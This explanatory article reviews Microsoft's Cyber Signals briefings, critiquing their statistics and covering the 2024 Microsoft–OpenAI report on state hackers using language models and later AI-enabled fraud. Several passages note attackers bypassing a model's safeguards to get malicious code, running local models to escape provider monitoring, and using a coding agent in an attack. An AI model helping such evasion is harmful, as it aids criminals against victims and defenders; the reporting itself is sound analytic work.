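# Microsoft's Cyber Signals Briefings and Their Reporting on AI-Enabled Fraud

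## What Cyber Signals is and how it has appeared since 2022

Microsoft's security business began publishing Cyber Signals, a series of short reports on cyberattacks and online fraud, in February 2022. Each issue covers one subject, such as ransomware or attacks on schools, and combines figures from Microsoft's systems with an account of how the attackers work and advice on stopping them. Microsoft had published nine issues by April 2025, two of which deal mainly with AI. The February 2024 issue came out alongside joint research with OpenAI on state-backed hackers' use of language models, and the April 2025 issue covers fraud that criminals commit with AI tools.

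Reports like Cyber Signals are common in the security industry. Security software sends its vendor records of what happens on customers' machines, and the vendor's analysts use them to work out which attacks belong together and who is probably behind them. The resulting information about who attacks computer systems, how and why is called threat intelligence. Vendors usually charge for the most detailed intelligence and publish free digests, called threat briefings, for a wider audience. These briefings also give vendors a place to mention the products they sell to stop such attacks. Microsoft calls Cyber Signals a "cyber threat intelligence brief". Biometric Update, in *Microsoft customers need to step up authentication, says Microsoft*, called it a "quarterly marketing publication".

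### The launch and the first issue

Vasu Jakkal, then Microsoft's corporate vice president for security, compliance and identity, announced the series on 3 February 2022 in a short blog post, Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* (2022). She promised a new issue every quarter and hoped to reach chief information security officers, chief information officers, chief privacy officers and their teams. The issues suit these readers because they mostly cover trends and advice, with little of the technical data, such as file fingerprints and network addresses, that an analyst would load into a detection tool.

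Jakkal justified the series by the scale of Microsoft's monitoring, citing 24 trillion security signals and the tracking of more than 40 nation-state groups and over 140 threat groups. "Security signals" is Microsoft's term for the records of activity that its products and cloud services send back, which it uses to detect attacks. The 24 trillion is a daily figure according to the methodology note in the first issue, though Jakkal's post gives no period. The daily total rose to 43 trillion by August 2022, 65 trillion by February 2024 and 78 trillion by October 2024.

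Most of the signals in these totals are presumably records of ordinary activity, and a rising total could come from more customers and more logging as easily as from more attacks. Microsoft has nonetheless encouraged readers at least once to treat the totals as counts of attacks. In its main text, the February 2024 issue, Microsoft's *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024), describes the 65 trillion signals as a measure of "malicious traffic". That is very hard to believe, since it would mean about 8,000 malicious events a day for every person alive.

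The first issue, *Identity Is the New Battleground*, covered identity, meaning the accounts and passwords people use to prove who they are online. Microsoft argued that even well-funded government hackers often prefer guessing or stealing a password to anything more elaborate, because it takes little effort and so many accounts have no second line of defence. Its main figure was that only 22% of Azure Active Directory customers had strong authentication in December 2021. Organisations use this cloud service, now called Microsoft Entra ID, to manage their employees' sign-ins. Microsoft defined strong authentication as either multifactor authentication, where the user confirms a login by a second means such as a code on a phone, or passwordless sign-in, which replaces the password with something like a fingerprint or a physical key.

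The 22% covers only users of one Microsoft service, and its unit is unclear. Jakkal wrote of "customers", while the chart in the issue has only "22% of Azure Active Directory", which could mean organisations or individual accounts. Microsoft also did not explain how many of a customer's employees needed the protection before the customer counted. The web version, Microsoft's *Identity is the new battleground*, also cites a figure from the company's 2021 annual report: 20% of organisations "fully employ" basic measures like multifactor authentication. The two figures are close but probably don't measure the same thing. Both support the claim that adoption was low, but neither shows whether it was improving. Microsoft did not repeat the 22% measurement in Issues 2, 3, 6, 8 or 9.

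According to the opening paragraph of the same web page, basic measures "like multifactor authentication" stop 98% of attacks. In the accompanying chart, the 98% figure is for five measures combined: antimalware software, minimal access rights, multifactor authentication, up-to-date software and data protection. A reader who relied on the opening paragraph alone would give multifactor authentication too much credit.

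The issue also reported that in 2021 Microsoft blocked 25.6 billion attempts to break into business accounts by brute force, 35.7 billion phishing and other malicious emails, and 9.6 billion malware threats. Phishing is social engineering by fraudulent message. Social engineering means deceiving people, rather than breaking software, to get access, money or information. These totals show that attackers try constantly, but not how many attempts got through.

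### Names for the attackers

A threat actor is a person or group that carries out attacks, and a state-affiliated actor works for or with a government. In the first issue, Microsoft named two state-affiliated actors, NOBELIUM, which it linked to Russia, and DEV-0343, which it linked to Iran. Later issues use weather-based names in which the second word indicates the country: Blizzard for Russia, Sleet for North Korea, Sandstorm for Iran and Typhoon for China. "Storm" followed by a number marks a group that Microsoft has not yet fully identified, such as Storm-1877, which steals cryptocurrency and often targets students.

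Anyone who reads the issues in order has to translate between the naming schemes. The February 2024 issue gives some older names in brackets, such as STRONTIUM for Forest Blizzard. By then, Microsoft said it tracked more than 300 actors. The methodology note in *Cyber Signals Issue 8* sorts them into five categories: nation-state actors, financially motivated actors, private companies that sell attack tools or services, influence operations, and groups in development, which are the Storms.

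### The parts of an issue

Each issue runs to roughly eight pages as a PDF, and Microsoft gives a reading time of 12 minutes for the two latest. The parts hardly change from issue to issue: an introduction, a "security snapshot", a threat briefing, a section on defending against attacks, a profile of an expert, and a methodology note in small print at the end.

The second issue, Microsoft's *Extortion Economics* (2022), is a good example of the series. It covers ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The cover shows one large number, over 80%, which is the share of ransomware attacks that Microsoft traces to common configuration errors. After a half-page introduction, the snapshot gives a few more statistics, such as the hour and 12 minutes an attacker typically needs to reach a victim's private data after the victim falls for a phishing email.

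The threat briefing holds most of the analysis. In it, Microsoft explains "ransomware as a service", in which developers rent their extortion software to other criminals, known as affiliates, who carry out the attacks for a share of the profits. A chart shows one group, DEV-0237, moving through at least six brands of ransomware between 2020 and 2022, so counting brands gives the wrong number of attackers. The defence section pairs four common weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and slow software updates, with four remedies. The profile is of Emily Hacker, an analyst who studied journalism and came into security as a technical writer.

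The methodology notes in Cyber Signals list the Microsoft products that supplied the data but seldom give the number of cases. The only explanation for the 80% ransomware figure is that it rests on "Microsoft engagements over the past year", with no count of those engagements or description of the organisations involved. Companies that work with Microsoft on a ransomware problem are not a random sample of victims, so the figure is decent evidence about Microsoft's caseload but weaker evidence about ransomware in general. The February 2024 issue has the fullest note, which describes a randomised trial with 149 participants, though the trial tested Microsoft's own AI assistant for security analysts.

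### The nine issues

| Issue | Date | Subject | Months since the previous issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2022 | Identity and passwords | – |
| 2 | August 2022 | Ransomware as a service | 6 |
| 3 | December 2022 | Connected devices and industrial equipment | 4 |
| 4 | May 2023 | Business email compromise | 5 |
| 5 | August 2023 | Sports events and large venues | 3 |
| 6 | February 2024 | AI in attack and defence | 6 |
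| 7 | May 2024 | Gift card fraud | 3 |
| 8 | October 2024 | Schools and universities | 5 |
| 9 | April 2025 | AI-enabled fraud | 6 |

The evidence in each issue varies with the subject. The third issue, Microsoft's *The Convergence of IT and Operational Technology* (2022), examined the computers that run factories, power grids and building systems. Microsoft found serious unpatched flaws in 75% of the most common industrial controllers on its customers' networks, and reported that 29% of the Windows systems on the networks it monitored were versions that no longer received support. It also described how a contractor's infected laptop spread malware into the factory systems of a large food and drink company during routine maintenance. According to Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* announcement of August 2023, the fifth issue drew on the company's security work for facilities in Qatar during the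 2022 football World Cup, so its evidence comes from close observation of only one event.

The fourth issue of *Cyber Signals*, *The Confidence Game* (2023), was the first to focus on fraud. It covered business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to send money or information. Microsoft had noticed criminals routing their traffic through home internet addresses so that it appeared to come from the victim's area. In its announcement of the issue, Microsoft counted 35 million attempts between April 2022 and April 2023, with "an adjusted average of 156,000 attempts daily". But 35 million over a year is about 96,000 a day, which doesn't obviously fit the adjusted average, and Microsoft didn't explain the adjustment in the announcement.

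Some of the numbers in Cyber Signals come from other sources. Issue 8 opens by saying that universities face 2,507 attempted attacks a week, and its footnote cites an April 2023 blog post by Check Point, a rival security company. SiliconANGLE, in *Microsoft highlights escalating cyber risks in education* (2024), put the number in its headline and presented it as a finding from Microsoft's data. Microsoft's own measurements in that issue are narrower. For example, it detected more than 15,000 messages a day that targeted the education sector with malicious QR codes.

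### A quarterly series in name

Only two of the eight intervals in the table are three months long, and the average is a little under five months. A quarterly schedule starting in February 2022 would have produced thirteen issues by April 2025, but Microsoft published nine. *Microsoft Quarterly Cyber Signals Report* (Kwee_Nguyen, 2023), a Microsoft community blog post introducing the fifth issue, still described the series as quarterly.

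On 25 November 2026, nineteen months after Issue 9 came out, Microsoft's *Cyber Signals* page still offered that issue, on AI fraud, as the latest edition. The text beside the link called it "the next edition". As of early December 2026, there is no known tenth issue and no known statement from Microsoft that it has ended the series. The series may be over, or Microsoft may be slow with the next issue, though the longest earlier wait was about six months.

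Microsoft has continued to publish threat reports under other names. The largest is the annual Digital Defense Report, which in 2020 replaced a series dating back to 2005. Cox (2026) presented the newest edition on 1 October 2026 in *Insights from the 2026 Microsoft Digital Defense Report*. The report (Microsoft, 2026) is about a hundred pages long, has chapters on AI, the threat landscape, cybercrime and resilience, and gives a figure of more than 165 trillion daily signals. Unlike Cyber Signals, it covers a fixed period, July 2025 to June 2026, and compares it with the preceding twelve months. Cyber Signals changes its subject with every issue, so it is poorly suited to tracking any one threat over time.

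Microsoft also has a newer publication, "Cyber Pulse: An AI Security Report", dated 10 February 2026. In April 2026, the menu of key reports on *Security Insider*, Microsoft's website for security executives, listed Cyber Pulse and the Digital Defense Report but not Cyber Signals. Microsoft now also publishes a quarterly report on email threats. The latest, *Email threat landscape* (2026), came out on 5 November and covers July to September. In it, Microsoft reported a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of the quarter, while QR code phishing declined.

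## The February 2024 issue and the joint research with OpenAI

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft published the sixth issue of Cyber Signals and a longer technical post, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its own post the same day. In all three, the companies reported that five hacking groups linked to the Russian, North Korean, Iranian and Chinese governments had been using OpenAI's large language models (LLMs), AI systems that respond in ordinary language or code.

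Most of the evidence is in Microsoft's technical post. Issue 6 covered the five groups in little more than a page and spent the rest on AI-powered fraud, a trial of Microsoft's own security assistant and advice to customers. The shortened account left some odd gaps. Microsoft listed Forest Blizzard, a Russian group, among the users of LLMs but described only its targets, not how it used a model. It mentioned that Charcoal Typhoon, one of the two Chinese groups, used LLMs for research, but not that the group also used them for help with scripts and messages to targets. Microsoft also didn't explain how it had found any of this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) gave each group one sentence and referred readers to Microsoft's technical post for the details.

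### How the companies found the accounts

Microsoft started from attackers it already knew. Its list of more than 300 included 160 nation-state actors and 50 ransomware groups, and it keeps records of the online identities and infrastructure, such as servers and internet addresses, that each one uses. In the technical post, Microsoft explained that the activity came from infrastructure it had already linked to these groups. It passed this information to OpenAI so OpenAI could look for misuse of its platform, and OpenAI closed the accounts it identified.

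So the companies recognised the user rather than the request. That is probably the only way to catch this kind of activity, since many of the requests were ordinary. A question about radar imaging, for example, is unremarkable from a student but significant from a Russian military intelligence unit. However, the method misses any group Microsoft doesn't know about and any known group that has moved to new infrastructure.

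In *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) objected to what he saw as the monitoring behind the finding, arguing that the companies could have known this only by spying on chatbot sessions. The sentence he quoted from Microsoft appears in Issue 6, which does not explain how Microsoft made the finding.

The route answers part of his objection, because the companies could find these five groups by starting from a list of suspect addresses, without reading everyone's conversations. One commenter under Schneier's post made a similar point and called the post's title misleading. But a person or a program must have reviewed the groups' own sessions. Microsoft knew that Crimson Sandstorm, the Iranian group, had asked for an email meant to lure prominent feminists to a website, and that a model had refused some of the coding requests from Salmon Typhoon,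 the other Chinese group. It also described Salmon Typhoon's behaviour "throughout 2023", which suggests that OpenAI either kept records or watched the accounts for months.

Schneier was therefore right that the providers can look at what users type and sometimes do. Much less evidence supports the idea that they found these groups by searching all their users' chats, but the February documents don't rule it out, because neither company explained what routine screening it applied to other users.

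Some readers replied that cloud companies obviously monitor their services, so "spying" was the wrong word. Schneier and Barath Raghavan answered them in June 2024 in *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, published on Schneier on Security. They drew on the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly, who had noticed that each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, and so underestimated the long decline. Schneier and Raghavan think people have likewise come to accept monitoring because they are used to it, and that regulators should work out what a healthy level of privacy would be instead of comparing with last year's. The essay addresses whether such monitoring is acceptable and adds no evidence on how much of it Microsoft or OpenAI did.

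### What the five groups used the models for

The table combines the accounts that Microsoft and OpenAI gave in their two posts. Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a chosen person.

| Group | State link | Kinds of use |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia: military intelligence (GRU Unit 26165) | Research on satellite communication and radar; basic scripting |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding think tanks and experts; understanding publicly known software flaws; basic scripting; drafting spear phishing text |
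| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran: connected to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, in Microsoft's assessment | Drafting phishing emails; code for apps and websites; questions about avoiding detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China: state-affiliated | Research on companies, technologies and security tools; scripting; translation and messages to targets; help with commands for use after a break-in |
| Salmon Typhoon | China: state-affiliated | Questions about intelligence agencies, notable people and regional politics; fixing code; translating technical papers; questions about concealment |

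The groups mostly used the models for work they were already doing. Emerald Sleet, for example, had been posing as universities and charities to get experts on North Korea to share their views by email, and it used the models to find such experts and help write to them. Microsoft compared some of Salmon Typhoon's questions to using a search engine. "We really saw them just using this technology like any other user," Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, told Reuters in an interview that Insurance Journal carried.

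Microsoft reported no significant attacks that used the models it monitored, and neither company had seen any "particularly novel or unique" techniques. OpenAI added that the activity was consistent with its earlier tests with outside experts, in which GPT-4 gave only "limited, incremental" help with malicious tasks beyond what existing non-AI tools could do. That judgement concerned a model released in 2023 and is not evidence of what the models of 2026 can do.

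These findings are good evidence that government hackers were trying out LLMs in 2023. Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, told Reuters that this was one of the first times, perhaps the first, that an AI company had publicly discussed such use. Western officials had been warning of it since 2023 but had given few specifics.

Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the scale of the activity. Neither Burt nor Rotsted would tell Reuters how much activity they had seen or how many accounts they had suspended. Microsoft called the five groups a "sample", chosen because they best represented the techniques that the industry would need to track, so five is not the total number of state-backed groups using LLMs.

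The purposes are also partly guesswork. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote that text was "likely" meant for phishing, and Microsoft thought that Forest Blizzard's satellite research "may pertain to" military operations in Ukraine. Neither company traced a model's answer to an email that a victim received. The statement about significant attacks covers only the models that Microsoft monitored, not any that a group ran on its own computers.

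The companies published neither the prompts nor the account details, so outsiders could verify little. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the allegations as "groundless smears". Russian, North Korean and Iranian officials did not immediately reply to Reuters.

### Nine proposed categories

Analysts describe how attackers work in standard categories known as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). Microsoft ended the technical post with a list of nine categories for the use of LLMs. The right-hand column below shows which groups Microsoft had placed in each category earlier in the post.

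| Proposed category | What it covers | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Gathering information on technologies and possible weaknesses | Forest Blizzard, Emerald Sleet, Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or improving scripts | All five |
| LLM-aided development | Building programs, including malware | None |
| LLM-supported social engineering | Translation and messages to manipulate targets | Emerald Sleet, Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon |
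| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding flaws in software | Emerald Sleet |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Refining the harmful code that an attack delivers | None |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Making malicious activity look normal | Crimson Sandstorm |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Getting round protections such as two-factor authentication | None |
| LLM-advised resource development | Developing tools and planning operations | None |

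The list looks like a draft. Four of the nine categories contain no group, presumably because Microsoft also drew on what it called "other potential misuse of AI" and was anticipating future misuse. The list omits two labels Microsoft applied to the Chinese groups, for help with system commands and for technical translation. The categories also overlap a lot. For example, asking a model to help build a hacking tool would seem to fit under both "LLM-aided development" and "LLM-advised resource development".

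A shared vocabulary is still useful because readers can't otherwise tell whether one security company's "AI-assisted targeting" is the same behaviour as another's "chatbot research", let alone add up the cases. The non-profit organisation MITRE maintains the standard catalogue, called ATT&CK, in which each technique has its own page listing known users and possible countermeasures. MITRE (2026) describes it as "a common language" for defenders. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who are staff at the AI company Anthropic, have since sorted a year of AI-enabled attacks into ATT&CK's categories.

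Microsoft wanted its nine categories added to ATT&CK or to ATLAS, a separate MITRE catalogue of threats to AI systems. In April 2024 MITRE added a single general technique to ATT&CK for attackers who obtain generative AI tools, as Industrial Cyber's *MITRE unveils ATT&CK v15 with upgraded detections, analytic format, cross-domain adversary insights* reported. MITRE had created the entry on 11 March, less than four weeks after the February posts. The entry covers research, basic scripts, social engineering and harmful code together, rather than listing the nine categories as separate techniques. Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a copy of the entry, cites Microsoft's and OpenAI's posts.

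MITRE later added two more specific entries to ATT&CK in its release of 28 April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). *Query Public AI Services* (2026) is the closest match to an item on Microsoft's list. It covers attackers who ask chatbots about possible targets and gives Kimsuky, another name for Emerald Sleet, as an example. *Generate Content* (2026) overlaps with Microsoft's social engineering category but also covers text, audio and video that people make without AI.

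Y-Security's *G0094 Kimsuky* (2019), a copy of MITRE's page on the group as it stood in November 2025, lists Kimsuky's LLM use under old techniques such as searching open websites. MITRE seems to have reasoned that using a chatbot to look for experts is not a separate technique. This is a sensible way to keep the catalogue short, but it makes it harder to find all the cases that involve AI.

These labels do little to help a target spot an attack in progress. MITRE warns in both 2026 entries that the activity happens largely out of the target's sight. A think tank can't see a hacker asking a chatbot about its staff, but the AI provider can, so the labels are mainly useful to AI companies and to researchers who compare their reports.

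### Microsoft's four principles

Microsoft also announced four principles for dealing with hackers who use AI, covering government-backed groups, organised manipulators and the criminal syndicates it tracks. If Microsoft finds such a group using its own AI services, it will act, for example by disabling accounts or limiting access. If the group is using another company's AI, Microsoft will promptly notify that company and share the relevant data, so that the company can check the finding and apply its own policies. Microsoft also promised to exchange information regularly with others in the field, and to tell the public what it finds and does, "as appropriate".

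Microsoft promised to notify other providers, as it had just done with OpenAI. OpenAI set out a similar four-part approach in its own post, sometimes in almost the same words, and added that it would use what it learned from these cases to improve its safeguards.

Burt told Reuters that the ban on these groups would apply whether or not they had broken a law or the terms of service. Like the detection method, the ban depends on who the user is. Reuters reported that it did not cover products such as Microsoft's search engine, Bing, so Salmon Typhoon could presumably have taken many of its questions about intelligence agencies and public figures there.

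The transparency principle had a weak start. Microsoft promised to inform the public about the "nature and extent" of the AI use it detects, then declined to give Reuters any indication of the extent. Microsoft could reply that the principle covers only use detected within its own systems, and that the accounts in this case were OpenAI's.

### What had changed by 2026

*AI as tradecraft*, a study Microsoft published in March 2026, described attackers who had built AI into their routine work, from researching targets to sorting stolen data. In 2024, Microsoft had described groups exploring a new technology. Most of the attackers in the 2026 study still used AI to produce text, code or media, and people still chose the targets and decided when to attack.

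The best-documented cases involve North Korean workers, in a group Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They use AI to write résumés, alter photographs and disguise their voices in interviews, and later to answer colleagues' emails and do the work itself. This goes well beyond polishing a phishing email, because the AI helps keep up a deception that can last for months. Microsoft reported disrupting thousands of accounts connected with these workers. That figure is vague and may include accounts that were not with AI services, but neither company gave as much detail in 2024.

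Coral Sleet, which Microsoft used to call Storm-1877, had gone further technically. It used AI coding tools to write and rework malware, and AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, to help set up fake company websites and test its software. It also bypassed a model's safeguards to obtain malicious code. In 2024, Microsoft had described a model refusing Salmon Typhoon's requests for such code.

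The evidence in the study is uneven. Microsoft inferred some of the AI use from emoji and chatty comments in the malware, which AI coding tools often leave behind. These are reasonable clues but don't prove that AI was used. Microsoft also lists many uses of AI in the passages on what attackers do after they break into a network, but it doesn't name a group or describe a case there. One of the study's examples of research into software flaws is the Emerald Sleet activity from the 2024 post.

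Microsoft still regarded two developments as early. It had not seen attackers use AI agents on a large scale, which it attributed to unreliability and operational risk, and it called malware that consults a model while running "experimental and uneven". There were already cases of both. MITRE's entry on generated content cites a campaign in which the attacker had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, document each phase of the attack. According to SecureWorld's *AI Is Now a Full-Lifecycle Weapon* (2026), Ukraine's cyber emergency team had reported malware that takes instructions from a language model and linked it to APT28, another name for Forest Blizzard. In 2024, Microsoft had reported that the same group was asking for help with basic scripts.

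The detection method of 2024 has since become easier to avoid. By August 2026, Emerald Sleet was running freely available models on its own machines, where no AI company can monitor it or close its account, according to research by the South Korean security firm Genians described in The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools*. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, discusses a Chinese espionage group that uses AI to expand its collection of malware, and expects that if others follow, analysts will find it much harder to tell which attacks come from the same group.

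## The fraud issues, from stolen gift cards to AI-made shops and job offers

The February 2024 issue gave fraud only a few paragraphs, much less space than government hackers. In them, Microsoft claimed that a three-second voice sample "can train a model to sound like anyone", and that even a voicemail greeting would be long enough.

Microsoft gave no source for this claim in the PDF, but it may have come from the company's own research. In *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) presented VALL-E, a Microsoft system that reads text aloud in a person's voice from a three-second recording. They trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 speakers. To copy a new voice, VALL-E turns the recording into a series of codes and predicts which codes would follow if the same person read the new text, much as a chatbot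 continues a prompt. "Train" is therefore the wrong word, at least for VALL-E, because the system is trained only once and then needs just the sample to copy each new voice.

Another possible source is McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023). The security company's researchers used a free online tool to copy a colleague's voice from three to four seconds of audio, and they judged the match themselves at "an estimated 85%". They found people with an unusual pace or rhythm harder to copy, so "anyone" was probably too strong in early 2024. Four months after the issue, Microsoft presented *VALL-E's* successor in *VALL-E 2* (2024), and its developers considered it the first system of this kind to match human speech. These results are evidence of what the tools can do, but they don't show how often criminals were using them.

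The fraud passage describes only one real case, in which Microsoft used AI to defend against fraud. After Microsoft ended its dealings with a company in Brazil, the company tried to get back into Microsoft's systems under a new identity, with its ownership hidden. Microsoft's AI systems used nearly a dozen risk signals to connect the new company with the old one and blocked it. Microsoft did not suggest that the company had used AI itself. Elsewhere in the issue, Microsoft reported an "influx of perfectly written emails" from attackers using AI, but did not say how many.

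### Storm-0539 and the gift card thefts

The next issue, Microsoft's *Inside the growing risk of gift card fraud* (2024), came out in May 2024 and covers a single group, Storm-0539, also called Atlas Lion. The group operates from Morocco and has been active since late 2021. It mainly targets companies that issue gift cards, including large retailers, luxury brands and fast-food chains.

An attack usually begins with text messages to employees' phones, some of them disguised as messages from the company's help desk. The messages link to a copy of the company's login page, which captures the employee's password and the digital token that proves they have signed in. The thieves then register their own device on the account, so that later requests to confirm a login go to them. They search the company's files and mailboxes until they know who issues gift cards and how, take over an account that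 can issue them, and create new cards. They then redeem the cards, sell them to other criminals, or pay people to cash them.

The group stays just below the limits that companies set. If the maximum value of a gift card is $100,000, Microsoft wrote, the group will issue one for $99,000. Microsoft had seen it steal up to $100,000 a day at certain companies, but gave no average or total.

Storm-0539 also gets cloud computing free or at a discount. It signs up for free trials and student accounts with cloud providers, and it poses as American charities to get non-profit discounts. To pass as these charities, it downloads genuine tax-exemption letters from their websites and registers web addresses that look almost like theirs.

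Microsoft reported that the group's intrusion activity rose by 60% between September and December 2023, and by 30% between March and May 2024. (The snapshot dates the 60% rise to late 2024, which hadn't happened yet.) According to the methodology note, both figures represent an increase in Microsoft's customer notifications and observations of the group, and they reflect "an increase in staff and resources spent monitoring this group". This undermines both figures, because more analysts will find more intrusions even if the thieves change nothing. The group may well be busier before holidays, as Microsoft says, but the 30% rise is very weak evidence of it. Microsoft left this caveat out of its announcement, a blog post also called *Inside the growing risk of gift card fraud*.

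The FBI had already warned retailers about the group on 6 May, in *Cyber Criminals Phishing and Smishing US Retail Corporations for Gift Card Fraud* (2024). It described much the same method and added the case of a company that noticed the fraudulent cards and changed its systems to prevent more. The group sent more text messages, got back in and looked for unredeemed cards, then changed the email addresses on them to its own. The FBI also reported that the group stole employees' names, usernames and phone numbers, which it could sell or use in further attacks. The FBI gave no figure for losses.

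Neither Microsoft nor the FBI mentioned AI in connection with Storm-0539, though the group may have used a chatbot to write text messages. The thefts relied on patience and a good knowledge of cloud systems. They also involved building convincing fake websites and choosing targets carefully, both of which Microsoft would describe a year later as easier with AI.

### Shops, job offers and tech support

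Microsoft published *AI-powered deception*, the ninth issue of Cyber Signals, on 16 April 2025. Its main argument is that AI has lowered the skill and cost needed for fraud. Criminals can research their targets and produce believable text, images, voices and websites with either ordinary AI products or tools made for the criminal market.

| Type of fraud | What AI does, according to Microsoft | Countermeasures Microsoft named |
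|---|---|---|
| Fake online shops | Writes product descriptions, reviews and business histories; makes images; answers complaints | Warnings in the Edge browser about misspelled or imitated web addresses; a blocker for scare pages |
| Fake job offers | Writes listings and emails; helps conduct interviews | Detection of fake jobs on LinkedIn; stronger login checks for employers |
| Tech-support scams | Can help research victims, but played no observed part in the main example | Warnings and automatic blocking in Quick Assist; Remote Help for companies |

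Microsoft wrote that setting up a convincing fake shop used to take days or weeks and now takes minutes. That is easy to believe given what AI tools can do. The shop can have invented customers and a false history, and a chatbot can deal with people who complain. A buyer who suspects fraud can ask the bank to reverse a card payment (a chargeback), but a chatbot that keeps offering plausible excuses delays that request. Microsoft did not name a shop or describe a case in which a chatbot had delayed a chargeback, and the issue contains no evidence of how common these shops are.

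In the job scams, criminals post false vacancies or take over a real employer's account. They then ask applicants for bank details, supposedly for verification, or ask them to pay for training and background checks. Microsoft advised job seekers to watch for delayed lip movements and robotic speech in video interviews, which might indicate a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. This advice will become less useful as the fakes improve. Microsoft also suggested checking the employer through the company's official website, which should stay useful longer because it doesn't depend on spotting flaws.

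The tech-support section is the most concrete. In mid-April 2024, Microsoft observed Storm-1811, a criminal group focused on ransomware, phoning people while posing as IT support. The callers persuaded victims to open Quick Assist, a Microsoft program that lets another person view or control a computer remotely. Storm-1811 is the only criminal group whose attacks Microsoft described in any detail in this issue on AI-powered fraud, but Microsoft said it "did not observe AI used in these attacks".

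Microsoft also wrote that much of the AI-powered fraud comes from China and Europe, "specifically Germany", and attributed this partly to the size of Germany's online market. Market size is a better explanation for criminals targeting German shoppers than for fraud coming from Germany. Microsoft gave no numbers for any country.

Some countermeasures directly target the Storm-1811 method. Windows users must now tick a box acknowledging the risk before they share their screen through Quick Assist. A system called Digital Fingerprinting also looks for signs of fraud and ends the session if it detects a likely scam. For internal support, Microsoft recommends Remote Help, which works only within an organisation. That would make it harder for an outsider to pose as the IT department, provided employees know never to accept a Quick Assist request. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit also works with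 police, which the company says has led to hundreds of arrests for tech-support fraud.

In January 2025, Microsoft began requiring its product teams to assess the risk of fraud and build in controls during design. This is probably the most important measure in the issue, because Quick Assist worked as intended in the Storm-1811 attacks, and a conventional search for security flaws would have missed the problem. A team that asked how a scammer might use a remote-control program could have added the warning from the start. The issue does not describe what an assessment involves, who checks it or whether it has stopped a product from being released.

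### What the blocked attempts measure

Microsoft opened the issue by reporting that, from April 2024 to April 2025, it had thwarted $4 billion in fraud attempts, rejected 49,000 fraudulent applications to become a Microsoft partner, and blocked about 1.6 million bot sign-ups an hour.

The methodology note defines the $4 billion as the total of "fraud and scam attempts against Microsoft and our customers" over 12 months, covering both consumers and businesses. The figure therefore includes fraud with or without AI, and Microsoft didn't say how much of it involved AI. It also didn't explain how it assigned dollar values to failed attempts, which is straightforward for a blocked card payment but not for a fake account that was never opened.

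Microsoft's figure of 1.6 million blocked bot sign-ups an hour comes to about 14 billion a year. That total counts attempts, and one program can make thousands of them, so there are fewer criminals and separate schemes than the total might suggest. Better blocking may also raise the count, because a determined operator has to try again more often.

Microsoft reported blocking an average of 4,415 suspicious Quick Assist connection attempts a day, about 5.46% of the worldwide total. That implies roughly 81,000 attempts a day. This is the most informative figure in the issue because it includes the share of all attempts that were blocked. But Microsoft didn't publish an estimate of how many of the other 76,000 or so were scams. Some of the blocked connections may also have been harmless, since "unverified connections" were among the reasons for blocking.

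These figures, like the totals of blocked attacks in the first issue, don't show how many people lost money. Estimating the harm would require the number of attempts that got through, the share of those that fooled someone and the amount each victim lost.

### A million false invoices

Microsoft (2026) has since described a case in much more detail in *Protecting organizations from AI-assisted executive impersonation and invoice fraud*. Between 3 and 5 August 2026, it detected a campaign of more than a million emails, nearly 88% of them sent to users in the United States. The senders posed as the chief executive or another senior manager of the recipient's company and told the accounts department to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000.

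This is business email compromise, the subject of the fourth issue of Cyber Signals, with more elaborate forgeries. A detailed invoice for a subscription to ServiceNow, a business software company, appeared below the supposed executive's approval. A forged conversation followed, in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase. The attackers had registered a lookalike ServiceNow web address on 31 July, only days before they sent the emails.

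Microsoft inferred the use of AI from the code behind the emails' layout, which had a highly uniform template, long comments explaining each section, neat labels and rows of equals signs. The comments are a reasonable clue, as they were in the malware from the March 2026 study. Microsoft also counted em dashes as a sign, but they are a poor clue because many people use them. Microsoft acknowledged that the signs "do not independently establish the extent" of AI's role, and Smalley (2026) repeated this caveat in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, an article for The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

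Even if AI wrote the template, it may have done little else. The invoice numbers and story stayed largely the same from email to email while the company and executive names changed, which an ordinary mail-merge program can do. Microsoft's opening statement that AI has helped attackers "construct emails tailored to their recipients" therefore goes further than the evidence from this campaign. The emails also contained mistakes, such as "ACH Parment" for "ACH Payment" in subject lines (ACH is an American bank transfer system). A language model would be unlikely to make that error unprompted.

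The email security company Mimecast found similar traces in another invoice scam. According to its *BEC Campaign Using AI Generated Fake Email Threads*, comments in the code labelled the parts of a forged exchange between a chief executive and an accounting department. This makes it more likely that criminals are building such templates with AI, but both companies relied on the same sort of clue, so the second finding doesn't show how reliable that clue is.

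Microsoft did not report how many recipients paid. It also did not explain how it calculated the $4 billion figure, and this campaign shows how much the method could matter. A million requests for nearly $50,000 each would total almost $50 billion if counted at the amount demanded, but unpaid requests would add nothing if only stolen money counted.

### What victims report to the FBI

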